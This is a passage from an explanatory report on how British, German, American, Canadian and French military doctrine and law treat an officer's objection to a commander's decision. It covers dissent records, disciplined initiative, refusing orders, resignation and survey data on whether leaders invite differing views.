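The final item allows a decision to stand "once all reasonable challenge has been considered", so objectors are entitled to have a reasonable challenge considered but not necessarily accepted. The guide then reserves the department's whistleblowing process for breaches of regularity or propriety. In British government, regularity broadly means acting within legal and financial authority, and propriety means meeting the standards expected in public business. The process therefore doesn't cover a plan that is lawful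 but merely bad.

The Army made this limit less clear when it reprinted the guide. The reprint's introduction offers options to people who feel that nobody is listening to their challenge, "including making a report to the MOD Confidential Hotline". A logistics officer who read only the introduction might think that an ignored warning about fuel qualified for a hotline report, but the guide's last item excludes it.

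### What the leadership doctrine adds

The British Army's *Army Leadership Doctrine* (2021) states the two-phase rule most plainly. Paragraph 2-08 requires leaders to create a culture in which followers recognise constructive challenge as a form of loyalty, but "once a decision is made everybody must commit to the plan". "Commit" is stronger than the guide's word, "accept", because an officer can accept a decision and then do as little as possible to carry it out.

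An appendix to the doctrine lists ten "diseases of leadership" that the military historian Richard Holmes identified. Several are failures to hear advice, such as not recognising that opposition can be loyal, refusing to look at facts after making up one's mind, and judging advice by the rank of the person who gives it. Another, "consent and evade", is a subordinate's failing, in which leaders openly agree to a plan to please their superiors and then avoid carrying it out.

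The doctrine also includes a story from Afghanistan. A new platoon commander had to attack a well-defended position at short notice and could see no route that did not put his soldiers at severe risk. He admitted this to his sergeant and section commanders, who had no solution either. Cuningham, a private who was listening, suggested blasting through the compound walls and sending an armoured vehicle through the gap. The platoon did so and broke into the first compound without casualties. The story is a good argument for ignoring rank, but it was easy to be candid because the officer had asked for help and nobody had a plan to defend. Cuningham would have needed more courage if the officer had already announced a different route.

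The two Army texts differ on unlawful orders. Paragraph 3-06 of the 2021 doctrine requires subordinates to refuse to execute an order they judge immoral, unethical or illegal. The 2023 note sets a weaker obligation, to "challenge" the order, and the Army does not explain the change.

### Do these texts bind anyone?

A commander who belittles an objector has ignored the guide, but it is hard to say what rule he or she has broken. The Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* as guidance and attached no penalty to its duty to challenge. The Army's reprinted guide uses "should" throughout.

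The 2021 doctrine looks tougher because its status page describes the contents as "mandatory regulations" or an approved code of practice, and warns that breaches could lead to disciplinary action under the Armed Forces Act. The preface, however, describes the doctrine as a guide to self-improvement that is not meant to restrict individuality. The status page also refers to health and safety law, so its wording may be a standard notice rather than a deliberate decision to make every sentence on leadership enforceable.

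Even if the strict reading is right, it is easier to enforce against subordinates, because failure to carry out a lawful order is easy to recognise, while whether someone has failed to "create a culture" is a matter of opinion. The rule on explaining a rejection would be the easiest to check, but it appears only in the guide.

In the 2021 doctrine, Sheridan Lucas, by then a warrant officer, recalled working as a lance corporal for a leader who was harsh, rude and quick to take credit for others' work. Lucas asked higher command for help and was told that the leader "is just trying to develop you". The complaint was about mistreatment, not a disputed plan, but an officer with an unwelcome objection faces a similar problem if the next commander up sides with their immediate superior.

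British doctrine therefore gives commanders better guidance than American doctrine on how to behave, but it isn't obviously better at making them follow it. It also leaves part of the Inquiry's criticism unanswered. The Inquiry wanted a process that gave people a chance to object, and the ministry's handbook at least recommended red teams and an audit trail. The Army reprinted only the handbook's page on courteous behaviour and cited the rest in a footnote.

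### Guidance since 2023

The Centre for Army Leadership (2024) announced at a November conference that it planned to publish a doctrine note on mission command in spring 2025. That would have been a natural place to explain how challenge works once an operation is under way. The Centre's list of *Army leadership publications* includes the 2021 doctrine, the 2023 note and a 2024 framework of leadership competencies, but not the mission command note. The list is undated, so this suggests, but does not prove, that the Centre never published the note.

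Taylor (2026), in *Elective Challenge for Junior Commander Development*, complained that the 2023 note offers only a one-page guideline on constructive challenge. Taylor is a corporal, and the Centre published the article in June 2026 as a personal view. The criticism is slightly unfair, since the note also spends several pages on why challenge matters and what forms it takes. But most of its practical advice is on that one page, with no worked example.

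Taylor's own proposal does not fill the gap, because "elective challenge" means volunteering for demanding work outside one's formal role, not questioning a superior's decision. The main example is a group of junior commanders who renovated a run-down corporals' club. Such work may well build confidence, but it does not teach subordinates how to tell a senior officer that a plan is wrong.

The Challenge Triangle, a training tool that the Centre had just released when Taylor wrote, is more relevant. Its three elements are consequences, standards and values, and the Centre intends it to be simple enough for every rank. According to Taylor, it is meant to give leaders confidence to enforce standards. That suits a corporal who sees a soldier skip a vehicle check, because the corporal can point to a rule. The logistics officer who prefers the ford has no such rule, since both crossings are lawful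 and meet the Army's standards. The officer must therefore argue almost entirely from consequences.

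## How do German and other armed forces treat a staff officer's objection?

American and British doctrine both call for officers to object, but provide little recourse if the commander dismisses the objection. For more than a century, the Prussian army and its German successors allowed a senior chief of staff to put a disagreement with the commander in writing, and also to take it to the chief of staff at the next higher headquarters.

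### Joint responsibility

The arrangement began after Prussia's defeat at Jena, when reformers wanted educated officers to run the army but high noblemen still commanded armies, whether or not they had the training. The German colonel Christian Millotat traced what followed in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Understanding the Prussian-German General Staff System* (1992). Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who created the general staff, worked around the problem by giving these commanders trained advisers. His successor, August von Gneisenau, turned the practice into a right to advise the commander until he made his decision. Some commanders resented this. In 1864 Field Marshal von Wrangel thought taking advice from a chief of the general staff was beneath him, and he changed his mind only after Moltke joined him on campaign.

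Under the principle of joint responsibility, a chief of staff shared responsibility for the commander's decisions. The commander still had the last word, and the chief of staff had to obey. In *Inside Hitler's High Command*, a history of German military leadership under the Nazis, Megargee (2000) concluded that a staff officer therefore had a duty to voice any disagreement and record it in writing.

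Siegfried Westphal, who ended the Second World War as chief of staff of the German command in the west, recalled a narrower rule in *Training and Development of German General Staff Officers* (1948). Chiefs of staff from corps level up were entitled to put their dissent on record in important cases, but the senior staff officer of a division was not. A chief of staff who did so still had to carry out the commander's will with all his energy, much as the two-phase rule requires. Millotat added that the objection went into the war diary, the headquarters' official log.

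If chiefs of staff had a duty to record every disagreement, a diary with no objection in it means that they agreed, but it means very little if they only had the right to do so. The accounts may differ on this because the army had no text to consult. When General Ludwig Beck, who headed the army's general staff in the 1930s, had the question examined, it turned out that officers had only ever passed on joint responsibility by word of mouth.

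### The general staff channel

A staff officer who remained dissatisfied could report the objection to the chief of staff at the next higher headquarters and, if necessary, on up to the chief of the general staff. If the senior staff officer agreed, he could ask his own commander to bring the junior commander into line. Megargee calls this route the *Generalstabsdienstweg*, or general staff channel.

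Suppose a corps commander insists on crossing a bridge that his chief of staff believes will collapse, rather than using a ford. The chief of staff could raise the objection with his counterpart at army headquarters, who could persuade the army commander to order the corps to the ford. The objection would reach someone who could change the decision, and nobody would have to disobey an order. An American logistics officer whose own chief of staff has overruled them has no comparable route.

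But the high command could also use the channel to give orders. During the First World War, Generals Erich von Falkenhayn and Erich Ludendorff increasingly ran the armies through their chiefs of staff and bypassed the commanders, a practice known as the "Chief System". While Karl von Einem commanded the Third Army, from September 1914 until the armistice, the high command replaced his chief of staff five times without consulting him, sending men who ranged from lieutenant general down to major. Einem wrote in his memoirs that this hurt and angered him, but Millotat found no sign that he did anything about it.

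By the Second World War, chiefs of staff no longer used the channel for disputes about command. Westphal recalled that they still wrote to one another about training and staff technique, and occasionally about tactics, but never without the commander's knowledge.

Subordinate commanders could instead depart from the order. Sonnenberger, in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, identified two justifications for this in the German army between 1806 and 1955: a fundamental change in the situation, or a higher responsibility to the unit.

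### The end of joint responsibility

Officers proposed to Beck that the army's new wartime manual for the general staff make the commander alone accountable. Beck refused because he did not want to give up joint responsibility, which had worked for so long. In 1938 he resigned in protest at Hitler's policy towards Czechoslovakia. His successor, Franz Halder, considered joint responsibility outdated and dropped it from the manual, which the army issued in 1939. From then on, a general staff officer was to treat every problem as if he were responsible for it himself, but only the commander answered to the outside world for the result.

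The exact date when chiefs of staff lost the right to enter dissent in the war diary is uncertain. Millotat wrote that they had it until 1938. Westphal put the repeal "probably early in 1939" but admitted that he did not remember exactly. Both dates could be right if Halder made the decision soon after taking over and field headquarters learned of it some months later. Both fall before the war began in September 1939.

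The motive for the change is also unclear. Westphal did not know whether Hitler had ordered it or the army had made it for its own reasons. Millotat attributed it to Halder and thought it reasonable, since most of the top commanders had by then trained as general staff officers and there were no longer any princes to supervise. But the change also suited the regime. Alfred Jodl, later Hitler's chief of operations, was among the officers who argued that an adviser with a share of the responsibility did not belong in a state built on obedience to one leader.

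### What did a recorded objection do?

Megargee argued that joint responsibility improved advice. Staff officers knew they would share the blame for a bad recommendation, and commanders, many of them noblemen without much military training, had a reason to take other ideas seriously. This is plausible but hard to prove, because staff officers rarely recorded an objection or appealed through the channel. If the practice made anyone more careful, it was probably because an objection could be recorded. For example, if a chief of staff may record that he advised crossing at a ford, the commander has a reason to hear the case for the ford, and the chief of staff has an equally good reason to check the water's depth before making the entry.

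Schooling might explain the quality of the advice just as well. Jörg Muth's book *Command Culture* compares how the American and German armies educated officers between 1901 and 1940. According to a HistoryNet review of the book, the German War Academy had no approved answers to its tactical problems and accepted any solution that worked. Officers who had spent years defending their own solutions may have argued well with or without a war diary. However, Schifferle (2016), in a review also titled *Command Culture*, called Muth's account serious but controversial and pointed to a revisionist school that reads the history very differently.

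A written objection should also let readers trace who advised what, but general staff custom worked against this. Hans von Seeckt, a prominent chief of staff in the First World War, described a commander and his chief of staff settling a question in private and emerging with "only one decision". By evening, he thought, neither would remember who had given in. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg called his partnership with Ludendorff a happy marriage and asked how any outsider could tell their contributions apart. Officers who admired such harmony were unlikely to record many of their disagreements in the war diary.

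The clearest evidence of harm comes from the Chief System, which Millotat blamed for paralysing the undivided responsibility of senior commanders. The high command held chiefs of staff, rather than commanders, to account for mistakes, and a commander whose chief of staff takes orders from someone else is not fully in command. But the harm came from the high command's direct channel to chiefs of staff and its power to replace them. A note in a war diary does not give orders to troops, so the experience of 1914 to 1918 is a poor argument against letting advisers write one.

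There is less evidence that officers used the record to protect themselves, though a chief of staff who shares the blame for every failure has an obvious incentive to object early and often. Westphal warned that officers would abuse the privilege if they used it too frequently, and wanted it kept for decisions on which a force's survival depended. He did not describe anyone who had abused it.

Despite this worry, Westphal wanted joint responsibility restored at army group level and in independent theatres of war, where he thought a chief of staff should sometimes restrain the commander. He had spent the war as a staff officer and admitted that he was speaking on his own behalf. He also thought that a chief of staff remained morally responsible after the repeal. In practice, the role depended heavily on the commander, since some without staff training treated the chief of staff as an office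 manager, while others later in the war relied too much on theirs. A right to record dissent might have helped the chiefs of staff who were treated as office managers, but it would have done little about commanders' overreliance.

Even a full right of appeal works only if someone at the top will listen. Hitler took personal command of the army in the winter of 1941, so the final appeal against one of his orders went to Hitler himself.

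### The Bundeswehr and Innere Führung

West Germany created new armed forces, the Bundeswehr, in 1955. Their leadership doctrine, *Innere Führung* (roughly "inner leadership"), applies to every rank and treats the soldier as a citizen in uniform with rights and a conscience. The older general staff tradition continued alongside it for a small minority of officers. In the early 1970s, fewer than 4 percent of officer posts were general staff or admiral staff positions.

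Paragraph 615 of the army's 1987 command manual required general staff officers to be "obedient, independent and critical" advisers who, if necessary, "urge the commander to decide and act." In Millotat's account, these officers could press unrequested advice on a commander, who had to listen before deciding. They were responsible for the soundness of their advice, but no longer for the decision. Once the commander had decided, they carried out the order loyally. The army has since replaced the 1987 edition.

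The right to be heard was valuable, but it came only with general staff posts. In a German brigade of that period, only the operations officer, who was also chief of staff, and the logistics officer held such posts. At the river crossing, the logistics officer could therefore insist that the commander listen to the fuel problem, but the engineer who knew that the bridge was weak had no such right. Millotat, however, saw a trend towards expecting advice from all subordinates, with superiors listening when it seemed appropriate.

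German law also gives every soldier a formal way to object to an order, under the Military Complaints Code (*Wehrbeschwerdeordnung*). Soldiers may complain if they believe a superior has treated them wrongly (section 1). They must wait one night, so that tempers can cool, and file within a month (section 6). They receive a written decision with reasons (section 12), and nobody may penalise them because the complaint turns out to be unfounded (section 2). But filing a complaint does not excuse them from carrying out the order in the meantime (section 3). Soldiers can also write to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces without going through their superiors.

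These protections are strong, but they exist mainly for soldiers with a personal grievance. A logistics officer who thinks the ford is the better crossing has suffered no wrong, and so would probably have no valid complaint.

A German officer can sometimes refuse a task on grounds of conscience, not just complain about it. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to continue working on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. The court held that his freedom of conscience protected him. However, Pfaff objected to taking part at all, and the ruling does not protect an officer who merely considers a plan unwise.

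### Canada, France and NATO headquarters

Under article 19.02 of Canada's main military regulations, long titled the *Queen's Regulations and Orders*, a member who receives an order that conflicts with an earlier one must "orally point out the conflict" to the superior who gave the later order. If the superior still insists, the member must obey the later order. The rule covers very few disagreements, but it specifies what the subordinate must say, to whom, and when to stop, unlike American doctrine on candor. Section 29 of the National Defence Act separately allows members to submit grievances about the administration of the forces and forbids penalties for doing so.

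In France, article D4122-3 of the Defence Code requires subordinates to report without delay when they find an order materially impossible to execute. The duty applies if they are ordered to take a tank over a bridge that cannot bear its weight, but not if they would merely prefer to cross at a ford.

The French army also divided staff work differently from the German army. General de Serrigny, who served on Philippe Pétain's staff at Verdun, described a system in which a few officers in the commander's personal cabinet helped him develop his ideas while the chief of staff kept the battle supplied. None of them shared responsibility for the decision in the German sense.

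These differences cause trouble in NATO headquarters, where officers from several traditions work for one commander. Millotat, who had served in one, wrote that when German general staff officers pressed their advice on allied commanders, the commanders often completely failed to understand this behavior and often took it for insubordination. The Bundeswehr trains its officers to press their advice, so a German officer may seem rude to allies when he does so.

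The table compares the main rules. "None" means that the rules discussed here contain no such provision, though other national laws may.

| Force | Duty to speak | Right to a record | Commander's duty to answer | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German general staff, until 1938–39 | Yes, for staff officers | Yes, from corps level up | None | Appeal through the general staff channel |
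| Bundeswehr | Yes, for general staff officers (1987 rule) | None for advice; written decision on a formal complaint | Must listen to general staff officers; reasons required only for decisions on complaints | No penalty for an unfounded complaint |
| U.S. Army | Yes, honest and independent recommendations | Only a nonconcurrence on formal staff papers | None | Promise of no reproach, without a procedure |
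| British Army | Yes, a duty to challenge | None for dissent | Should explain why a challenge failed | Should not sideline the challenger |
| Canada | Yes, if two orders conflict | None | None | No penalty for submitting a grievance |
| France | Yes, if an order is impossible to execute | None | None | None |

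## What may an officer do once the commander has decided otherwise?

An officer who has lost an argument with the commander can respond in several ways. From least to most serious, the officer can carry out the decision, ask the commander to reconsider, depart from the order to serve its purpose, refuse it, ask to be relieved, resign, or speak publicly. Law and doctrine permit the first two much more freely than the rest.

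Suppose the logistics officer in the river-crossing example has argued for the ford at the decision briefing. Fuel trucks are slow on the northern road, and the officer expects the tanks to run short by noon if the brigade uses the bridge. The commander asks several questions, accepts the risk because the bridge is faster, and tells the staff to plan for the bridge. The order is lawful, and the commander gave it knowing the objection.

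### Carrying out the decision

Under the two-phase rule, an officer who has argued against a decision normally then commits to carrying it out. Victor Krulak, a retired Marine lieutenant general, gave an example in a 1986 essay that the Marine Corps Gazette (2016) republished. Rear Admiral James Doyle commanded the naval attack force for the American landing at Inchon, Korea, in September 1950. He thought the waters and the supply problems made Inchon a bad choice, and he pressed General Douglas MacArthur to land about 30 miles away. MacArthur refused, and Doyle committed himself fully to Inchon. The landing succeeded, and Krulak gave Doyle much of the credit.

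Krulak's example is a landing that succeeded, which makes Doyle's obedience look wiser than anyone could have known it was beforehand. But the logistics officer, who knows where the trucks will fall behind, is well placed to move a reserve of fuel close to the bridge before the tanks cross.

The officer's manner also matters. The British Army's *Followership* (2023, paragraph 34) warns that a raised eyebrow on receiving a leader's direction can damage the leader's credibility and sow dissent in the team. The logistics officer should therefore brief the battalions without grimacing. But if a battalion commander asks how long the fuel will last, the officer should still say honestly that it will run out around noon, because supporting a decision doesn't require hiding its risks from the people who will face them.

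### Asking the commander to reopen the question

The logistics officer has no new information for the commander, and repeating the argument would mostly use up goodwill. The military historian Richard Kohn recommended George Marshall's example in *Dissent*, revised from a lecture he gave to Marine officers in 2022. Marshall, the U.S. Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, recalled that he "swallowed the little things" so that he could fight President Roosevelt on the big ones.

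Saving objections for important matters works for someone who can tell which matters are important. Marshall, in Washington, knew about most of the war, but a staff officer in a brigade may think a fuel shortage is minor when it is about to stop a division.

Krulak described a way to pursue a rejected idea without going behind anyone's back. The officer addresses a paper to the highest authority concerned and hands it to the immediate superior, who will probably forward it with an unfavourable comment, but someone higher up may still adopt the idea. This process is far too slow for a crossing at dawn, but the logistics officer could use it later to argue that every brigade needs more fuel trucks.

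Krulak's own experience with the chain of command was discouraging. As a captain, he sent up a proposal, with statistics and photographs, to mount an anti-aircraft machine gun on a light truck. The staffs above him buried it until the commanding general happened to drive past while the battery was firing the gun.

### Departing from the order to serve its purpose

A subordinate who departs from an order changes what the unit does before the commander has agreed. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual covers this disciplined initiative in paragraphs 1-59 to 1-64, and its test can be reduced to four conditions. These conditions give opposite results for two officers in the same brigade.

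| Condition | A battalion commander finds the bridge destroyed | The logistics officer still prefers the ford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The orders and the plan no longer suit the situation (para. 1-59). | Met. Nobody can cross. | Not met. The bridge is standing, and the commander knew about the fuel. |
| The action furthers the higher commander's intent (paras. 1-62 and 1-63). | Met. Troops can still reach the far bank by dawn. | Doubtful. The commander weighed the same purpose and reached a different answer. |
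| The benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation (para. 1-63). | Probably met, unless another unit is about to fire on the ford. | Not met. Trucks at the ford leave the tanks at the bridge without fuel. |
| The subordinate tries to contact the commander first, if time permits (para. 1-64). | Met if the radio is dead or waiting would lose the crossing. | Not met by acting alone. The commander is in the same headquarters. |

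The first condition in paragraph 1-59 covers an unforeseen enemy move, a new threat, or a "golden opportunity" that offers a better chance of success than the original plan. The opportunity has to emerge as the situation changes. The ford was there all along, so it doesn't qualify, even if a stubborn officer might describe it that way.

The Army also says in paragraph 1-64 that subordinates who are unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent.

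General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, had gone further in May 2017. According to the Army News Service (2017), he wanted "disciplined disobedience to achieve a higher purpose". In his example, a young officer is ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy but sees that the enemy is on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 and shouldn't have to call back to ask. The 2019 manual's rule of reporting first, if time permits, is more cautious and more sensible, because the commander may also want Hill 101 for artillery observers without having said so, and a short call would reveal that.

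Milley was thinking of battlefields where the call is impossible. *Disciplined Disobedience* (Mac Gillavry, Stříbrný and Macháč, 2026) argues that such conditions, more than doctrine, determine how much independence an army can allow. In Ukraine, jamming cuts small units off from their headquarters, and drones make it almost impossible to send runners, so junior leaders have to decide for themselves.

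Mac Gillavry and his co-authors also separated responsibility from blame. An officer whose decision turns out badly is responsible for the result, but is not to blame if the decision was reasonable on the information available. The same standard ought to apply to successes. In 1940 Erwin Rommel ignored an order to halt at Avesnes, in northern France, and left his division strung out over 30 kilometres without adequate communications. He got away with it because the French failed to mount a serious counterattack, but that does not show that he was right.

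The British version, intelligent disobedience, takes its name from the American writer Ira Chaleff, who modelled it on guide dogs that refuse to lead their owners into traffic. Clark (2017), in *The Intelligently Disobedient Soldier*, illustrated it with Walther Rubarth, a German sergeant who crossed the Meuse near Sedan on 13 May 1940. Rubarth had orders to hold his objective and wait for reinforcements, and an infantry officer who joined him told him to set up a defensive position. Rubarth replied that his team could get behind the French troops who were holding up the neighbouring division. The officer agreed, and the attack helped break open the French defences.

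In Clark's account, Rubarth won the argument before he acted. He departed from his original orders, but the story is better evidence for listening to sergeants than for disobeying officers. Clark also noted that negative examples from the 1940 campaign were rarely recorded, so nobody knows how many such departures ended badly.

Neither the American nor the British version lets a staff officer overrule a choice the commander made with full knowledge. The British Army's paragraph 47 refers to new information, moral or legal objections, and the follower's authority as a subordinate commander, but a logistics officer doesn't have that authority. Unlike Milley's young officer, who can see something the commander could not see when giving the order, the logistics officer sees what the commander saw and gives it more weight. If the bridge collapses at midnight while the commander is out of contact,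 the logistics officer should take the news to the deputy commander, who can redirect the trucks.

### Refusing an unlawful order

In the United States, disobedience is an offence under Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice only if the order was lawful. The Manual for Courts-Martial's explanation of Article 90 allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so subordinates disobey at their own peril. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The manual also rules out disobeying an otherwise lawful order for reasons of conscience, religion or personal philosophy.

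Obeying an order is also risky. Under Rule 916(d) in the same manual, acting on orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

In British law, too, disobeying a command is an offence only if the command was lawful (Armed Forces Act 2006, section 12). English law has no general defence of superior orders, so a soldier who commits a crime under orders usually cannot use the order as an excuse.

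Under section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act (*Soldatengesetz*), soldiers must not obey an order if obeying would be a criminal offence. They may also disregard an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, such as an order to wash the commander's private car. Soldiers who commit an offence on orders are guilty only if they recognised that it was an offence or if this was obvious in the circumstances.

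An order to shoot prisoners is easy to judge under all three systems, but other unlawful orders are less obvious. Suppose the brigade commander solves the fuel problem by telling the logistics officer to carry fuel to the bridge in ambulances marked with a red cross. The Geneva Conventions reserve the emblem for medical use, so the order is unlawful, but a tired officer might not be certain of that at midnight. The best first step is to raise the problem and ask for the brigade's lawyer. The commander may not have thought about the emblem, and may withdraw the order before anyone has to refuse. If the commander insists, the officer should refuse openly. The original order to use the bridge is still lawful, even if the tanks are short of fuel.

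The duty to refuse became a political dispute in the United States in November 2025, when six members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video addressed to the armed forces. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight* quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain: "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." At the time, President Trump was deploying the National Guard around the country and ordering strikes on boats that his administration accused of smuggling drugs.

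In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Kelly a letter of censure for the video and other criticism. In it he called for considering a cut to Kelly's rank and pay and raised the possibility of prosecution, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). Kelly sued. The administration also tried and failed to indict lawmakers over the video, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026).

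On 12 February Judge Richard Leon barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. Law & Crime reported that he agreed Kelly's remark about illegal orders was a plain statement of settled military law. Hegseth appealed, and after the hearing on 7 May, Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that one judge thought the court was unlikely to set a general test for what retired service members may say.

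The lawsuit concerns a retired officer's right to speak, so it does not change when a serving officer may refuse an order. Kelly was right about the law, but he left out how hard it is to apply. Soldiers who watched the video still had to decide for themselves whether a particular boat strike was lawful, and those who got it wrong risked a court-martial.

### Refusing a lawful order

In *Breaking Ranks*, Andrew Milburn (2010), then a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued that officers must sometimes disobey a lawful order that looks disastrous. He defined an immoral order as one likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates, where the likely benefits do not clearly outweigh the harm. He pointed out that officers belong to a profession with its own ethics, and that they swear to support and defend the Constitution but, unlike enlisted troops, do not promise to obey their superiors.

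He also thought that officers were sometimes the only people who could prevent a calamity, because Congress, the courts and the voters were too slow. One of his examples was the American decision in May 2003 to disband Iraq's security institutions. If any reasonable person could have predicted the resulting insurgency, he asked, would the chain of command not have been justified in refusing?

Milburn asked 20 senior officers at the Marine Corps War College under what circumstances disobedience or dissent would be justified, and all of them could imagine disobeying a lawful order. That result is less striking than it sounds, because the question presupposes that such circumstances exist.

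Milburn's definition of an immoral order is the weakest part of his argument. If an order is moral only when its benefits "clearly" outweigh the harm, almost any close decision could qualify as immoral. The logistics officer believes that tank crews may die so that the brigade can save an hour. Milburn concentrated on strategic decisions but held that the same principles apply whoever gives the order. The officer might therefore be obliged to disobey a commander who weighed the same danger in good faith and reached the opposite conclusion.

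In *Breaking Ranks?*, Yingling (2010), an Army officer who had served three tours in Iraq, objected on constitutional grounds that Milburn allowed officers to substitute their own morality for the law and for the lawful orders of elected or appointed leaders. Voters can remove a president who makes a terrible decision, but not a colonel. The argument from the oath is also weak, because Article 90 applies to officers whatever their oath says.

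Kohn sharply distinguished dissent from disobedience. He defined dissent as disagreeing with an authority or a consensus at some risk to oneself, and he held that officers have an obligation to dissent. He ruled out defying a lawful order entirely where it would undermine civilian control. He also accused Milburn of presenting MacArthur's conduct in Korea as an example to follow. This seems to be a misreading, since *Breaking Ranks* mentions MacArthur only to explain why an earlier scholar, Samuel Huntington, insisted on obedience.

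Kohn was more lenient about decisions in the field. He described an American air controller, a major, who near the end of the Vietnam War twice refused to mark a village for attack. A South Vietnamese brigade had reported fire from the village, but the major had flown over it many times without being shot at, and he thought the attack would kill innocent people. His superiors took him off flying duty and brought him before General John Vogt, who heard his explanation in private and sent him back to fly.

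Kohn admitted that another commander might have punished the major severely. The order was also less clearly lawful than he suggested, because an attack on a village full of civilians may well be illegal. The major knew something from his own flights that the people giving the order did not, whereas the logistics officer has no such knowledge.

About a third of the officers in Milburn's survey preferred less open methods, such as leaking to trusted journalists or "slow-rolling" (deliberately stalling). One Army colonel called slow-rolling the most common form of disobedience he or she had seen. Milburn condemned it, and his reasons are convincing. An officer who objects openly accepts the consequences and may persuade the superior to think again, while one who stalls does neither and may be wrong. If the logistics officer quietly sends the trucks late, the tanks will run out of fuel and the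 brigade will mistakenly blame the road for the delay.

### Asking to be relieved, or resigning

Officers who cannot support a plan may ask the commander to give the job to someone else. This is not disobedience as long as they keep working until they get an answer, but the commander may refuse. The request would be a poor choice for the logistics officer because the brigade would lose the person who knows most about the fuel problem, only hours before the crossing, and the commander might take it as a threat. Asking to be replaced makes more sense when the disagreement is lasting, for example when an officer objects to the commander's attitude to risk in operation after operation and they no longer trust each other.

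Resignation ends the officer's career as well as the assignment. Krulak's advice to anyone who could not put full effort into a decision was "Quit—just quit." His model was Merritt Edson, a Marine brigadier general who opposed the president and the navy secretary's position on reorganising the armed forces in 1947. When Edson failed to change it from inside, he retired and immediately made his case in print and before Congress.

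The advice about resigning suits a general in Washington better than a staff officer in the field. An American officer's resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it, which would be too late to affect an operation already under way. Enlisted soldiers cannot resign to avoid a battle, and Milburn thought this obliged senior officers not to resign merely to ease their consciences. He therefore favoured a public resignation over a silent one. He also told officers to ask whether a successor would carry out the same order and do more harm.

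In *Should General Dempsey Resign?*, published in Strategic Insights, Don Snider considered when the senior "stewards" of the Army profession may dissent publicly, resign or retire over a policy. He had in mind policies that these leaders believe are so mistaken that they would be ineffective and might endanger the country, which is far more serious than a fuel shortage at one bridge.

One of Snider's examples was Gregory Newbold, director of operations for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2002, who left quietly before the invasion of Iraq. He published his criticism in *Time* magazine in April 2006, three years into the war. This supports Milburn's point that a silent departure changes little, although nobody can know whether a public resignation in 2002 would have changed more. But if generals often resigned publicly, presidents would have a reason to choose ones who shared their politics.

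### Speaking publicly

Krulak's rule on publishing matches the rule on speaking in a headquarters. Officers may publish as much as they like before a formal decision, but should not challenge it in public afterwards. Robert Heinl, a Marine colonel, learned this after three years in Haiti, when he gave a magazine an accurate account of François Duvalier's oppressive government, which Washington officially treated as an ally. He received an official reproof and lost a medal already being prepared for him. Billy Mitchell, an Army brigadier general, went much further after the First World War. While still in uniform, he publicly attacked the competence and loyalty of officials who rejected his ideas on air power, and a court martial convicted him.

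The law gives serving officers less freedom to speak than civilians have. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of an officer who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. Hegseth relied mainly on that ruling in his dispute with Kelly (Reason, 2026). Judge Leon refused to extend it to a retired officer, but he thought Hegseth might have had a case against an active-duty officer, according to The Washington Times (2026).

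Serving officers can still criticise the military in print, as Yingling did when he accused America's generals of failure. An article on War on the Rocks used his case to draw up criteria for acceptable dissent, which should avoid supporting a partisan narrative, stay professional, attack nobody personally and show a clear grasp of civilian control. Yingling's two positions are consistent, since he criticised his superiors without claiming a right to disobey them.

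Federal law also protects lawful communications with members of Congress and inspectors general, so an officer with a serious complaint has an alternative to staying silent or going to the press.

If the logistics officer tells a reporter about the plan before dawn, the enemy could learn where the brigade will cross. After the operation, the officer will know whether the tanks ran out of fuel, and could write a professional article on how many fuel trucks an armoured brigade needs, without mentioning the commander, and submit it for security review.

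## How often do officers speak up in practice?

Nobody has counted how often officers hold back an objection they should have made. The closest measure is survey data on whether soldiers think their leaders want to hear different views. In late 2015, about two-thirds of the U.S. Army's active-duty leaders thought so, but only about half of its junior sergeants did. The other evidence is a well-known study of false reporting, a few accident inquiries and many complaints from serving officers.

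### What the surveys asked

The U.S. Army has surveyed its leaders about leadership since 2005. *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 20,015 soldiers, from sergeants to colonels, collected between 28 October and 7 December 2015. The reported margin of error was 2.5 percentage points or less.

On the most relevant survey item, about two-thirds of active-duty respondents agreed that senior leaders in their unit "encourage the expression of different perspectives and points of view". Among sergeants and staff sergeants, 51% agreed and 27% disagreed. The researchers treat 20% or more negative responses on any item as a possible problem.

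This item measures whether people feel invited to speak up, not whether they actually speak up. A major who agrees with the statement may never have contradicted anyone. The item also doesn't separate differing advice from dissent, though presumably fewer people would feel welcome to dissent.

Other answers suggest that many subordinates take no part in planning. Only 56% of respondents said their immediate superior had developed them by involving them in planning or decision-making, and 61% said the superior had stayed approachable for input and questions.

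The survey also covered freedom to act. The table gives the percentage of active-duty respondents in each rank group who answered favourably.

| Item | Sergeants and staff sergeants | Senior sergeants | Warrant officers | Lieutenants and captains | Majors to colonels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied with the freedom they have in their duties | 62% | 82% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Unit members may make decisions about their own duties | 62% | 82% | 79% | 74% | 83% |
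| Unit members may learn from honest mistakes | 63% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 85% |
| Feel encouraged to find new and better ways of working | 66% | 82% | 81% | 71% | 81% |

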